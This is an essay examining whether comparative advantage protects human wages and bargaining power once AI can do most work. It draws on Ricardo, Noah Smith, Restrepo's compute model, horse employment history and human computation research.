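# Does lasting comparative advantage protect human bargaining power as AI advances?

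## The question and the claims it depends on

Comparative advantage is a principle about who should do which work when some producers are better than others. David Ricardo formalised it in 1817, and economists first used it to explain why countries trade. Some economists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that even if machines become better than people at every task, it will still make sense to leave some tasks to people, so people will still have jobs. Whether people will have jobs is a separate question from whether they will keep their bargaining power, which is the ability to win better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something.

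It matters because people without money or rank have sometimes moved the powerful by refusing to work. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, lists some of the ways: truck drivers can strike, factory workers can halt production, police can stand back while a protest brings down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. In Israel in March 2023, after three months of growing protest against the government's plan to overhaul the judiciary, a general strike stopped most public life. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then called for a temporary halt to the plan, as Krämer reported in *Israel* (2023). (The strike came on top of huge demonstrations, so it is hard to say how much it won by itself, and the protesters did not trust the pause.)

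Workers have also needed leverage against employers to get a share of what new machines produce. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises what an extra worker adds to output and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, pairs their view with the example of hand-weavers displaced by power looms in the Industrial Revolution. Productivity rose while wages stagnated and working conditions worsened, which the paper attributes to the weavers' lack of bargaining power. The looms presumably also made an hour of hand-weaving worth less, so the example does not cleanly separate the effects of Acemoglu and Johnson's two conditions.

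Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raises the political version of the worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if this need goes, the bargain between citizens and government may stop working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about economies, cultures and states in general. It argues that all of these serve people partly because they run on human labour and thinking, and that we find it hard to judge how much this reliance has helped us because we have never seen it absent. The paper warns of a step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people.

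### The reassuring argument in five claims

Someone who thinks comparative advantage answers these worries needs all of the following:

1. People will always have a comparative advantage in something.
2. So there will be paid work for them.
3. The pay will be good.
4. Others will need the work enough that withholding it hurts.
5. Firms and states will therefore keep serving people's interests.

The economics writer Noah Smith defends the first three claims in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post republished with clarifications in 2026. Smith is certain only of the first. He thinks plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible and perhaps likely, but the argument for them requires some limit on the amount of AI that does not apply to people in the same way. The post is about jobs and pay, and in it he does not argue for claim 4.

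Claim 1 is easier to believe once one separates comparative advantage from *absolute advantage*, which is being able to produce more of something than another producer from the same resources. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at everything: the master sets up the loom faster, spots faults sooner and makes twice as much cloth in a day. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding takes time away from weaving, and the workshop loses much less when it uses an hour of the apprentice's time instead of the master's. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resource its opportunity cost, and whoever can do a job at the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage in it. The apprentice has the comparative advantage in winding bobbins, despite being worse at it than the master, because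 the apprentice's time is less valuable in other uses.

The example works because the master has only so many hours. Smith suggests that the equivalent limit for AI is *compute*, the computing resources that AI systems use to do work. In *We Won't be Missed*, an economic model of a world with very capable AI, Restrepo (2025) measures compute as the number of computations that all the data centres and chips in an economy can perform per unit of time. Restrepo cites estimates that the total rose from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and roughly 10^21 by 2023, a millionfold increase. The amount available at any given time is still finite, so compute used for one job cannot be used for another at the same moment.

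Restrepo's definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) suits this argument better than most because it separates knowledge from resources. AGI here means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute, at some finite cost. An economy could have that knowledge and still leave some work to people, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. The definition also covers physical work, on the assumption that computers can control machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo treats a therapist's warmth as something that enough extra compute could make up for, though the cost might be too high to be practical.

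None of this depends on there being *human-only tasks*, meaning tasks that people can do and that machines, at a given date, cannot do to the required standard. Smith says so explicitly and grants that AI may someday beat people at every conceivable task. The argument that "there will always be something only humans can do" is different and more fragile, because a better machine can refute it, while no improvement in machines refutes claim 1.

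### Where the chain can break

Comparative advantage may keep people in paid work, but it does not guarantee that they earn enough to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) imagines AI systems that can replace workers in every task and that multiply until their hardware competes with farms for land, making land and therefore food expensive. A person in that world could still have a comparative advantage in something and an employer willing to hire them, yet earn too little to buy enough to eat. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* wrote that comparative advantage shows which producer should do which task to maximise output, "not what anyone gets paid". The commenter added that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, even without AGI.

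(Barnett's prediction concerns wages only. People could live well on dividends, state benefits or charity while their wages collapsed. But those incomes come from owning things or from other people's decisions, and a strike protects neither.)

Smith accepts that this can happen and gives horses as an example. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them once motor vehicles arrived, because the stable land in cities and the human effort of keeping horses had more profitable uses. People would compete with AI for energy. Smith gives two replies. Compute may run into limits of its own, such as the cost of chip factories, well before AI has taken all the energy. If compute does not hit such limits first, most governments would probably step in by capping the resources that AI may use or by taxing its owners. The second reply assumes that states will go on protecting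 people (claim 5) in order to show that people will earn a decent living (claim 3), but whether states will go on protecting people is the question in dispute.

For the sake of argument, Borretti grants that people will still be paid well, adopting a forecast by the economist Alex Imas in which machines make the commodities and people move into work where the human element is part of what the customer buys, such as personal chefs, boutique fitness instructors and live performers. These jobs may well be nicer than factory work and pay better. But if all the world's podcasters went on strike, nothing would happen, and a strike by chefs or fitness instructors would annoy their customers without disrupting food supplies, freight or policing. Good pay therefore does not by itself give workers bargaining power over an employer or a government. Borretti has picked convenient cases, though. Imas's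 list of durable jobs also includes nurses and childcare workers, and if they walked out today, people would feel it within hours. It is harder to say how much people would feel it once machines could nurse.

Restrepo's model leads to the same gap between pay and importance, which shows up in the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to the figures that Kulveit and colleagues use. The labour share can fall while wages rise. In an invented example, a country has an income of 100, of which workers earn 60. If income grows to 10,000 and pay doubles to 120, every worker is twice as well off, but the labour share drops from 60% to 1.2%. In Restrepo's model the share also falls, heading towards zero as compute grows, while average wages end up higher than before AGI, provided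 that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo closes by noting that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

Even if claim 4 is true, claim 5 may not follow. Medieval peasants grew all the food, so withholding their work would have hurt a great deal, but they had little say because, as Borretti observes, they were poor, illiterate and scattered, and could not act together. Claim 5 could also be true even if an earlier step in the argument for it fails. Retired people have no work to withhold, yet Borretti counts them among the most powerful groups in Western countries. Borretti also thinks that institutions might keep serving people for a good while out of inertia.

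### Human computation as evidence

AGI in Restrepo's sense has not arrived, though the automation of some kinds of work is already well advanced. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models produced all or almost all of some engineers' code. He also cited an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

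There is no data yet on an economy where machines can do everything, but there is a smaller record of what happens to people who do the work that machines cannot do. It comes from *human computation*, in which people carry out steps of a computing process that machines cannot yet do well. For example, a program that needs to know what a photograph shows can send it to a person, collect the answer and carry on. In *Human Computation*, a 2011 survey of the field, Quinn and Bederson trace the modern use of the term to a 2005 doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Luis von Ahn. He defined it as using human processing power on problems "that computers cannot yet solve".

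Quinn and Bederson draw two tests from this and similar definitions. The problem must be the kind that computers might someday solve, and the system must direct what the people do. Writing for Wikipedia fails the second test because contributors choose which articles to create. Searching satellite images for a missing person passes both tests. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared at sea in 2007, thousands of volunteers went through more than 560,000 images but did not find him. Other people have done such work for pay, for the fun of a game, or without quite noticing, as when visitors to a website have to type out a distorted word.

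This history is useful because its dates are known. The designers of these systems chose their tasks because machines failed at them, so each system marks a task that only humans could do at a known date. We can also look up when machines caught up, and what the people doing the work had earned or won by then. Twenty years later, we can check the forecast implied by von Ahn's "yet". *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) examines the 250 research articles that the field's main conference published between 2013 and 2024. It reports that generative AI can now do many of the tasks that researchers used to give to crowds of people, and that this undermines core premises of the field. The researchers had started to move on before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. From about 2018 their articles turned towards how people and AI systems make decisions together, and by 2023 "crowd" and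 "worker" no longer appeared as a pair in the conference's titles and abstracts.

Quinn and Bederson's first test biases the evidence, because people in this field picked problems that looked like computation, which one would expect machines to learn soonest. The record leaves out work such as sitting with a dying patient or answering to a court for a decision, so the speed at which machines took over human computation tasks may overstate the speed for work in general. Many of the tasks were also small enough for almost anyone to do, and a worker whom an employer can replace with another person in minutes has little leverage, whatever machines can do. The record can't test claim 1, since a person who loses a task to a machine still has a comparative advantage in something else. It does bear on pay, and on whether anyone had to give way when workers wanted better terms.

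## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it assumes

Claim 1, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, is close to arithmetic. Whoever has the lower opportunity cost of making a good has the comparative advantage in it, as in Ricardo's trade example. In the usual telling, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Portugal is better at both. But in the time it takes to make a unit of cloth, England could make about 0.83 units of wine (100 divided by 120), and Portugal could make about 1.13 (90 divided by 80). England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, which means Portugal must give up less cloth for each unit of wine. England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal in wine.

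Both countries can gain by specialising and trading. If each makes one unit of each good for itself, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine, the same hours produce 2.2 units of cloth and about 2.1 of wine, instead of two of each.

The one exception is if AI and people were perfect substitutes, meaning that AI could replace people at exactly the same rate in every task. Neither side would then have a comparative advantage in anything. Tabarrok (2025) explains how strict this condition is in *What About The Horses?*, an essay defending the value of human work. An AI that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. The rates will surely differ, so claim 1 holds.

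### What happens to the doctor's fee

Smith's main example on Noahpinion applies this to AI. One unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour-long appointment and would produce much less doing anything else. With one unit of compute and one doctor, the total is $2,200 if the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total is $1,000 plus the small amount the doctor can produce elsewhere. So the doctor keeps the appointment, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

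Compute is scarce in the example, but suppose companies keep building data centres. The owners of compute take the $2,000 engineering projects first and then move on to less valuable ones. Eventually the best alternative use of a unit of compute is worth less than $1,000, say $900. A clinic can then rent the unit for $900 and get an AI appointment worth $1,000. If five human appointments are worth one AI appointment, nobody will pay more than $900 for the five, so a doctor can charge at most $180 for each. When the best alternative use is worth $100, the limit is $20.

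In general, the doctor's fee cannot exceed $200 (what the appointment is worth) or a fifth of the price of compute, whichever is lower. The fee has fallen by 90% even though the doctor still has the comparative advantage in seeing patients. The AI is still five times better at doctoring, and its lead in engineering is still larger.

The five-to-one exchange rate may overvalue the doctor, since five mediocre opinions may not add up to one good one. It may also undervalue the doctor, because some patients will pay extra for a person. The calculation gives a ceiling on the fee only in money, and $20 could buy more than it does now if AI has made everything else cheap.

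*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a form that fits ordinary jobs. A firm can hire someone for an hour to do a task, or it can buy compute and pay someone for a fraction of an hour, *v*, to check and correct the result. It uses AI when the compute plus the checking costs no more than the hired hour. If the wage is *w* and the compute for the task costs *C*, the condition is

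*C* + *vw* ≤ *w*.

Rearranging it shows that a person can keep the task only at a wage below *C*/(1 − *v*). If checking takes a tenth of an hour, the limit is $20 an hour when the compute costs $18, and $2 when it costs $1.80. Expensive compute protects human tasks, as Smith thinks it will, and so does slow checking. If checking takes half an hour, the limit with $18 of compute rises to $36.

### Does it matter how much AI there is?

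When readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for this to help, he answered that "no amount of physical abundance" could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, including on the things AI does best. That spending raises the value of AI's best uses, and therefore the opportunity cost of putting AI to less valuable ones. Smith concludes that the opportunity cost keeps rising without limit.

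He is right that the principle survives any amount of AI, for the arithmetical reason above. But it doesn't follow that opportunity cost will rise, because opportunity cost depends on what one more unit of compute could do, not on the total value of what AI produces. Water is more useful to us than almost anything else, but a litre from the tap costs almost nothing because there is so much of it. Smith's readers could not refute the principle by naming bigger numbers, but with those numbers a doctor's fee can fall from $200 to $20, which was presumably what bothered them.

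Logic alone can't settle whether the supply of compute will grow faster than the demand for it. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two historical patterns that suggest opposite outcomes. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. When an industry makes more of a product, it usually learns to make it more cheaply. An AI worker is both a kind of labour and a manufactured product, so it isn't obvious which pattern to expect.

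Recent prices favour the second. Econlib cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a case where the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold every year. Work that takes $1 billion of compute today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Under the formula above, the highest wage at which a person could keep a given task would fall by three quarters every year.

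The fall could also be slower. *From AGI to ASI* notes that better systems may need much more compute, and that AI research may take up a large part of the new supply. Econlib adds that demand grows as prices drop, and argues that hardware is nearing its physical limits. Transistor gates on today's chips are spaced about 140 carbon-atom widths apart, which it says leaves room for only about a 140-fold improvement. But that figure compares lengths, and chips have at least two dimensions. Shrinking both by that factor would fit about 20,000 times as many transistors into the same area, and better software can cut the cost of a task without any shrinking. A physical limit must exist, but it looks too far away to protect anyone's wages soon.

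Smith also expects a very rich society to pay people well. He suggests that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They could afford it, but a patient who can rent a better AI doctor for $100 has no reason to pay a human $2,000 unless they specifically want a human. Smith's update to the post cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, once machines take over the last task that only people could do.

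### Pay, jobs and who gains

Even in Ricardo's example, comparative advantage does not fix the terms of trade. England gains if it gets more than 0.83 units of wine for a unit of cloth, and Portugal gains if it gives less than 1.13. At 0.84 nearly all the benefit goes to Portugal, and at 1.12 nearly all of it goes to England. Every price in between is consistent with comparative advantage, so the price must depend on something else, such as the strength of demand or how badly each side needs a deal.

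The level of pay is also open, and the formal models Susskind reviews in *What will remain for people to do* disagree about it. In Susskind's earlier work, machines push people into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. A more optimistic model by Acemoglu and Restrepo relies on the economy continually creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs either. Ricardo's example uses all of England's 220 hours because it assumes that everyone works. Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, points out that no economic law makes the number of jobs match the number of people who want one. The kinds of work people do may also keep changing. Smith worries that, within a decade, doctoring could pass to AI and then return to people as the opportunity cost of compute rises, after medical schools have declined.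 He also doubts that doctors and hairdressers would be happy with a 10% raise while a few owners of AI became quadrillionaires.

Ricardo's countries are also free to stop trading. If the terms are bad enough, England can make its own wine, so no deal can leave it worse off than it would be alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* shows why this freedom matters by imagining that the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine. An efficient dictator would divide the work between the two countries just as free trade would. The Portuguese would still have their comparative advantage in wine, but they would be killed if they refused to make it. Comparative advantage describes the best division of labour, but both sides are guaranteed to benefit only when each is free to refuse.

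### What happened to horses

Horses never had that freedom, and their decline is the usual counterexample to the reassuring argument. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the United States had 85% fewer horses in 1960 than at the peak.

The less familiar early history of horse work favours the optimists. A horse can move about 50 times as much by towing a barge as by pulling a cart, yet overall demand for horses held up through the canal age. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Demand for horse work lasted about 150 years after the canals opened.

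Then engines became good enough to do nearly everything horses did. The essay uses an invented farm to show why comparative advantage didn't help. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough gives one acre to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles for hire. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's feed, stabling and care cost for the day, the farmer is better off without the horse. Cheaper feed didn't save the real horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but stables, vets and the farmer's own time still cost money.

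Tabarrok gives several reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. He thinks engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies a lot from task to task, which leaves room to specialise. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology. Finally, people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on goods and services that other people provide.

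The first reason is the weakest. The tractor on the invented farm is five times better than the horse at ploughing and ten times better at hauling, so the two are not perfect substitutes, yet the farmer may still get rid of the horse. Readers of *What about the horses* also pointed out on the forum LessWrong that real horses could find their own food, heal and reproduce. One reader thought mass production mattered more than any fixed ratio, because wherever engines had even a slight lead, factories could add engines much faster than breeders could add horses. That reader estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if AI makes what they produce cheap enough.

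His point about technology is better, because people have in fact used one machine after another to become more productive. It works for as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. In the comments on the horse history, its author sketches a simple model in which wages can hold up indefinitely if the tools that help people improve fast enough. If those tools improve by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more, human work eventually becomes obsolete. (The author also accepts that AI might make living cheaper across the board, where tractors mostly made feed cheaper, and that this weakens the comparison with horses.)

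I find ownership the most

 convincing of his reasons, but it has little to do with comparative advantage. It protects people who own shares in AI, and it protects everyone else only if the owners want what they sell. Dillon's remark about horses applies here: we still keep them for fun, and we keep far fewer than when we needed them for work.

### Competition for energy and land

A low wage is less of a problem if necessities are cheap, but AI could make some of them expensive. Smith's argument depends on compute being the limiting resource, which holds only as long as nobody can freely turn more energy and land into more compute. If AI's owners can do that, they may outbid everyone else for energy and land. Smith mentions a similar market outcome on the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

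Steve Newman, a technology blogger, pressed Smith on this in March 2024, in emails published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman imagined a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and asked why it would spend anything on feeding and housing slow human workers when the same resources could build chip factories that would soon pay for themselves. Farmland could hold solar panels, and a farm robot could clear the ground for a factory. At any given moment compute is scarce and an hour of human work is useful, but over a longer period the resources that keep the human alive might be best used to make more compute.

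Smith pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Newman replied that the world could presumably keep building factories anyway, or build more of the previous generation, and Smith agreed. Costly factories therefore slow the growth of compute but do not cap it. Smith said he didn't know whether putting everything into making compute would be worthwhile, and that it depended on the technology.

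Smith and Newman ended up largely agreeing. If nature limits how efficiently we can turn resources into AI, there should be plenty of work for people. If it doesn't, governments could get the same result by limiting the energy that data centres use, or share out the wealth so that people don't need jobs, for instance by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. If none of this happens, a potentially large part of the population ends up in misery, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman did not expect nature to impose any serious limit.

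Smith's 2026 introduction to the post goes further. He now says that readers can take the post as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never uses up too much of the energy and land that people need. This turns a forecast about markets into a proposal for a law. Such a law could work. In the doctor example, a cap that kept the price of compute at $2,000 would keep the doctor's fee near $200. But patients would get appointments worth $200 when they could have had ones worth $1,000, and the owners of AI would have a continuing reason to lobby for the law's repeal.

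All of this still assumes that AIs or their owners have to buy what they want. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. Peaceful trade could have made the Europeans richer, as Ricardo's model implies, but taking the land could make them even richer.

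### The cost of working with people

In Smith's example, dealing with the doctor also costs nothing. In practice, someone has to book the appointment, pass on the records and check the diagnosis. Suppose this costs $5 more for each human appointment than for an AI one. When compute costs $100, the most a clinic will pay the doctor falls from $20 to $15. If the extra cost is $25, the clinic would lose money even if the doctor worked for free. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in seeing patients, but nobody would hire them at any wage.

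Critics of the reassuring argument sometimes compare people in an economy with advanced AI to a seven-year-old in ours. A seven-year-old also has a comparative advantage in something, but most offices would pay to keep the child out because an adult would have to supervise and fix the work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since plenty of seven-year-olds could stock shelves or do simple cleaning and don't partly because the law forbids it. But it does show that being slower is only part of the problem, because a worker who takes up more productive colleagues' time can reduce the group's total output.

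*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen inside a firm even when a person is better than AI at the step in question. The paper models production as a sequence of steps. When AI does a chain of consecutive steps, a person has to check only the last result. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds a check.

In a hypothetical job with three steps, each check of AI work costs $5 and compute costs almost nothing. A person can do the middle step for $4, compared with $5 for using AI and checking its work. But with a person in the middle, the firm pays $5 to check the first step, $4 for the person's work, and $5 to check the last step, or $14 in total. If AI does all three steps and the whole chain succeeds 70% of the time, the firm needs about 1.4 attempts on average, with one check per attempt, and pays about $7. The firm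 therefore gives the middle step to AI, even though the person is cheaper for that step alone.

There is some evidence that firms already behave like this. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Anthropic's AI models with descriptions of the order in which workers do their tasks. They compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. The pattern fits their model but doesn't prove that people were better at the steps they lost. For one of their two datasets, they also had to use a language model to infer the order of the tasks, though the results held when they changed how it did so.

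AI might also make people easier to work with by briefing them, translating for them and checking their output cheaply. Demirer and colleagues allow for savings of this kind when a firm redesigns its jobs. In a forum discussion, *Comparative advantage and AI*, one side argues that when unequal parties don't trade, the difference in power usually matters less than their inability to coordinate. We don't trade with mosquitoes, for example, because they can't make agreements. People can, which gives them an advantage over mosquitoes and horses. One reply was that we may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if we could trade with them.

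## Wages and the labour share when AI can do every task

Smith's doctor earns a good fee only while compute is expensive, and we cannot tell from comparative advantage whether it will stay expensive. In Restrepo's model, which relies on some strong assumptions, the price of compute falls as it becomes plentiful but levels off above zero, and wages level off too. The economy keeps growing while wages do not, so the labour share falls towards zero.

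### How the model works

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the compute, and *α* is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If *α* is 50 for filling in tax returns, 100 units of compute do as much as two accountants. If *α* is infinite, machines cannot do the work at all. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, with *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling every amount doubles output.

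Restrepo makes two assumptions about technology. One is AGI: every *α* eventually reaches a finite value above zero and stays there. The other is that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. (Restrepo cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 operations per second in the long run. That is a limit, strictly speaking, but it is 10^33 times today's capacity.)

The results depend on whether work is *bottleneck work* or *supplementary work*. Whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of bottleneck work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity, without its price soaring, while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing food and energy, delivering goods, science and policing. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be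 supplementary.

The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. Most people use it for a step that AI cannot do yet, but in Restrepo's sense, AI could be doing nearly all of the bottleneck work. The economists Benzell and Fradkin say in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the model, that people at the conference where Restrepo presented it wanted a different name.

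### Why AI makes both the bread and the wine

Restrepo's first result is that AI ends up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory suggests that if AI has a comparative advantage in bread and people have one in wine, AI should make the bread and people the wine. Restrepo replies in his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, that an abundance of bread is little good without wine.

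Full specialisation by comparative advantage can keep output far below what the economy could produce, as an invented example shows. Two people can each make one unit of bread or one unit of wine a day. AI needs one unit of compute to make a unit of bread and two to make a unit of wine, so people have the comparative advantage in wine. Output is the square root of the product of bread and wine, so making much more of one without the other does little to raise it. With 100 units of compute, if AI makes only bread and people make only wine, the economy produces 100 units of bread and 2 of wine, and output is about 14. If AI makes some wine as well, the economy can produce 52 units of bread and 26 of wine, and output is about 37. With 10,000 units of compute, output is about 141 under full specialisation and over 3,500 if AI makes both.

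The two people still make only wine, so comparative advantage still determines what they do. But Ricardo's theory predicts only that at least one side will specialise, not that both will. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In this example, AI is the large country, and it keeps growing.

The general proof works the same way. Since compute can do every task, output grows without limit. Suppose only people do some bottleneck job. The number of people is limited, so the amount of that work stays fixed, and by the definition of a bottleneck its value grows without limit. Eventually that value exceeds the cost of doing the work with compute, and it becomes worthwhile to move some compute to the job.

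### Wages stop growing

If all work is a bottleneck, AI eventually does some of every kind of work. From then on, each worker is worth the compute they save. If a winemaker makes one unit of wine and frees two units of compute, the economy gains as much as it would from two more units of compute. Workers therefore add the most by doing the task, among those they can do, that would take AI the most compute. Restrepo calls the compute needed to replicate an hour of that task the worker's *compute-equivalent units*, or CEU.

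If *H* is the number of people with a given skill, the economy's total resources, measured in compute, are *Q* plus the sum of CEU × *H* over all skills. With constant returns, doubling these resources doubles output. Output must therefore be proportional to them:

output = *A*(*Q* + sum of CEU × *H*),

where *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A worker in a competitive market earns what they add, which is *A* × CEU.

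Suppose *A* is 1 and all human work is worth 10 units of compute. When *Q* is 100, output is 110 and the labour share is 10/110, or 9.1%. When *Q* is 10,000, output is 10,010 and the labour share is 0.1%. Total wages are 10 in both cases. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by 9.1% in the poorer economy and 0.1% in the richer one.

*A* stays the same however much compute there is, because new compute goes into a balanced mix of everything. The ten-thousandth unit therefore adds as much output as the hundredth. This is why pay in the model does not keep falling towards zero as the doctor's fee does, from $200 to $20 and below. The opportunity cost of compute also does not rise for ever, contrary to what Smith expects.

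The constant wage depends on constant returns, an assumption that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt in *Discussion*, a published response to the model. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth. Tastes also matter, because Restrepo's output measures how well off consumers are as well as how much they get. As people grow richer, they spend their money on different things, have enough of some goods, and want others mainly because their neighbours don't have them. Doubling the quantity of everything may therefore not make us twice as well off.

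The labour share could also take a long time to fall. Restrepo counts each person as 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second of computing capacity, based on estimates for the human brain. Eight billion people would then equal between 8,000 and 8 million times the world's 2023 computing capacity. The formula would put the labour share at a half only when computing capacity matched the human total. If capacity kept growing as fast as it did between 2007 and 2023, that would happen between the mid-2040s and about 2060. It would happen sooner if AI can do our work with much less compute than a brain uses. Benzell thinks there is a better than 90% chance that the labour share will fall very far within a century of AGI, to between 5% and 20%, but less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%.

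### Work that AI leaves to people

AI may never take over some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported as a finding that most human work will not be automated because it is not important enough to bother with, but Restrepo calls this only a possibility. Pay for such supplementary work would not keep rising, because firms would use compute instead if people earned more than *A* × CEU. Firms leave the work to people because so many are already available to do it that their pay is too low to justify the compute.

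Some work may be valuable only because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since nobody would care about a machine's sprint time in the same way, however much compute went into it. Benzell's example is an old Jewish ceremony in which a father pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly family for his firstborn son. Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting the money, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

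Restrepo answers in his slides that athletes and artists have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art form we all considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages for only a select few. That seems right for star athletes but less convincing for nurses or teachers, who number in the millions and whom people may also want to be human. Thompson and colleagues do not think the point matters much for growth, since output can keep rising as long as AI can do a set of tasks that is enough to sustain growth.

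### If AI keeps getting more efficient

Restrepo assumes that each *α* eventually stops falling, but recent experience gives little sign of this. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

If every *α* halves, each worker saves half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so *A* doubles and wages stay the same. The labour share falls as it would if *Q* had doubled. If every *α* fell towards zero together, the labour share would also fall towards zero, while wages would stay the same.

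Wages are at greater risk when the compute needed falls unevenly across tasks. If one of the two people in the bread-and-wine economy can only bake and the other can only make wine, each earns 0.5 units of output before AGI. Afterwards the baker earns about 0.35 and the winemaker 0.71. If the compute needed for wine then falls to a hundredth of its former level while bread needs as much as before, *A* rises tenfold, the baker's wage rises to about 3.5, and the winemaker's falls to 0.07. A winemaker who could learn to bake would avoid this loss, so the outcome depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs and on whether any task still needs a lot of compute.

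### Can total wages fall?

In that example, the winemaker's pay collapses, but total wages never drop below their level before AGI. Restrepo uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone" to prove that total wages never drop below that level in any case the model covers.

In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, AGI cannot lower average pay. Suppose it fell from 100 before AGI to 80 after. Take 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce and let them work together in a zone without AI, as people did before. Under constant returns, a small copy of the old economy produces as much per person as the original did, so the zone produces 100,000. The rest of the economy loses the 80,000 these workers were adding, so total output rises by 20,000. That is impossible, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

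The proof assumes that the zone needs only people. Suppose each worker also needs an acre of land, and that before AGI the worker earned 90 and the landowner 10. Data centre operators now offer 60 for the acre. Moving a worker and an acre into the zone still produces 100, but the rest of the economy gives up the worker's wage plus 60. The proof now shows only that the wage is at least 40, so it could have fallen by more than half.

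Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in this case but thinks the scope for harm is limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that wages and rents together would still be at least as high as before, and says that we own the land just as we own our labour. But only some people own land. If the wage falls to 40, a farmer who owns the acre still has 100 altogether, while a tenant has lost 50 and receives no rent to offset it.

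Benzell similarly objects that a very powerful AI might need the wood before anyone could go into the forest to cut it. He adds that compute is the model's only capital, so it leaves out the chance that investors will stop building tools for people because building AI pays better. Fradkin calls the idea that people could simply recreate their old economy "a ridiculous argument". Even so, both expect average real wages to be higher a century after AGI than they are now. Benzell puts the chance at about 70% and Fradkin at about 80%.

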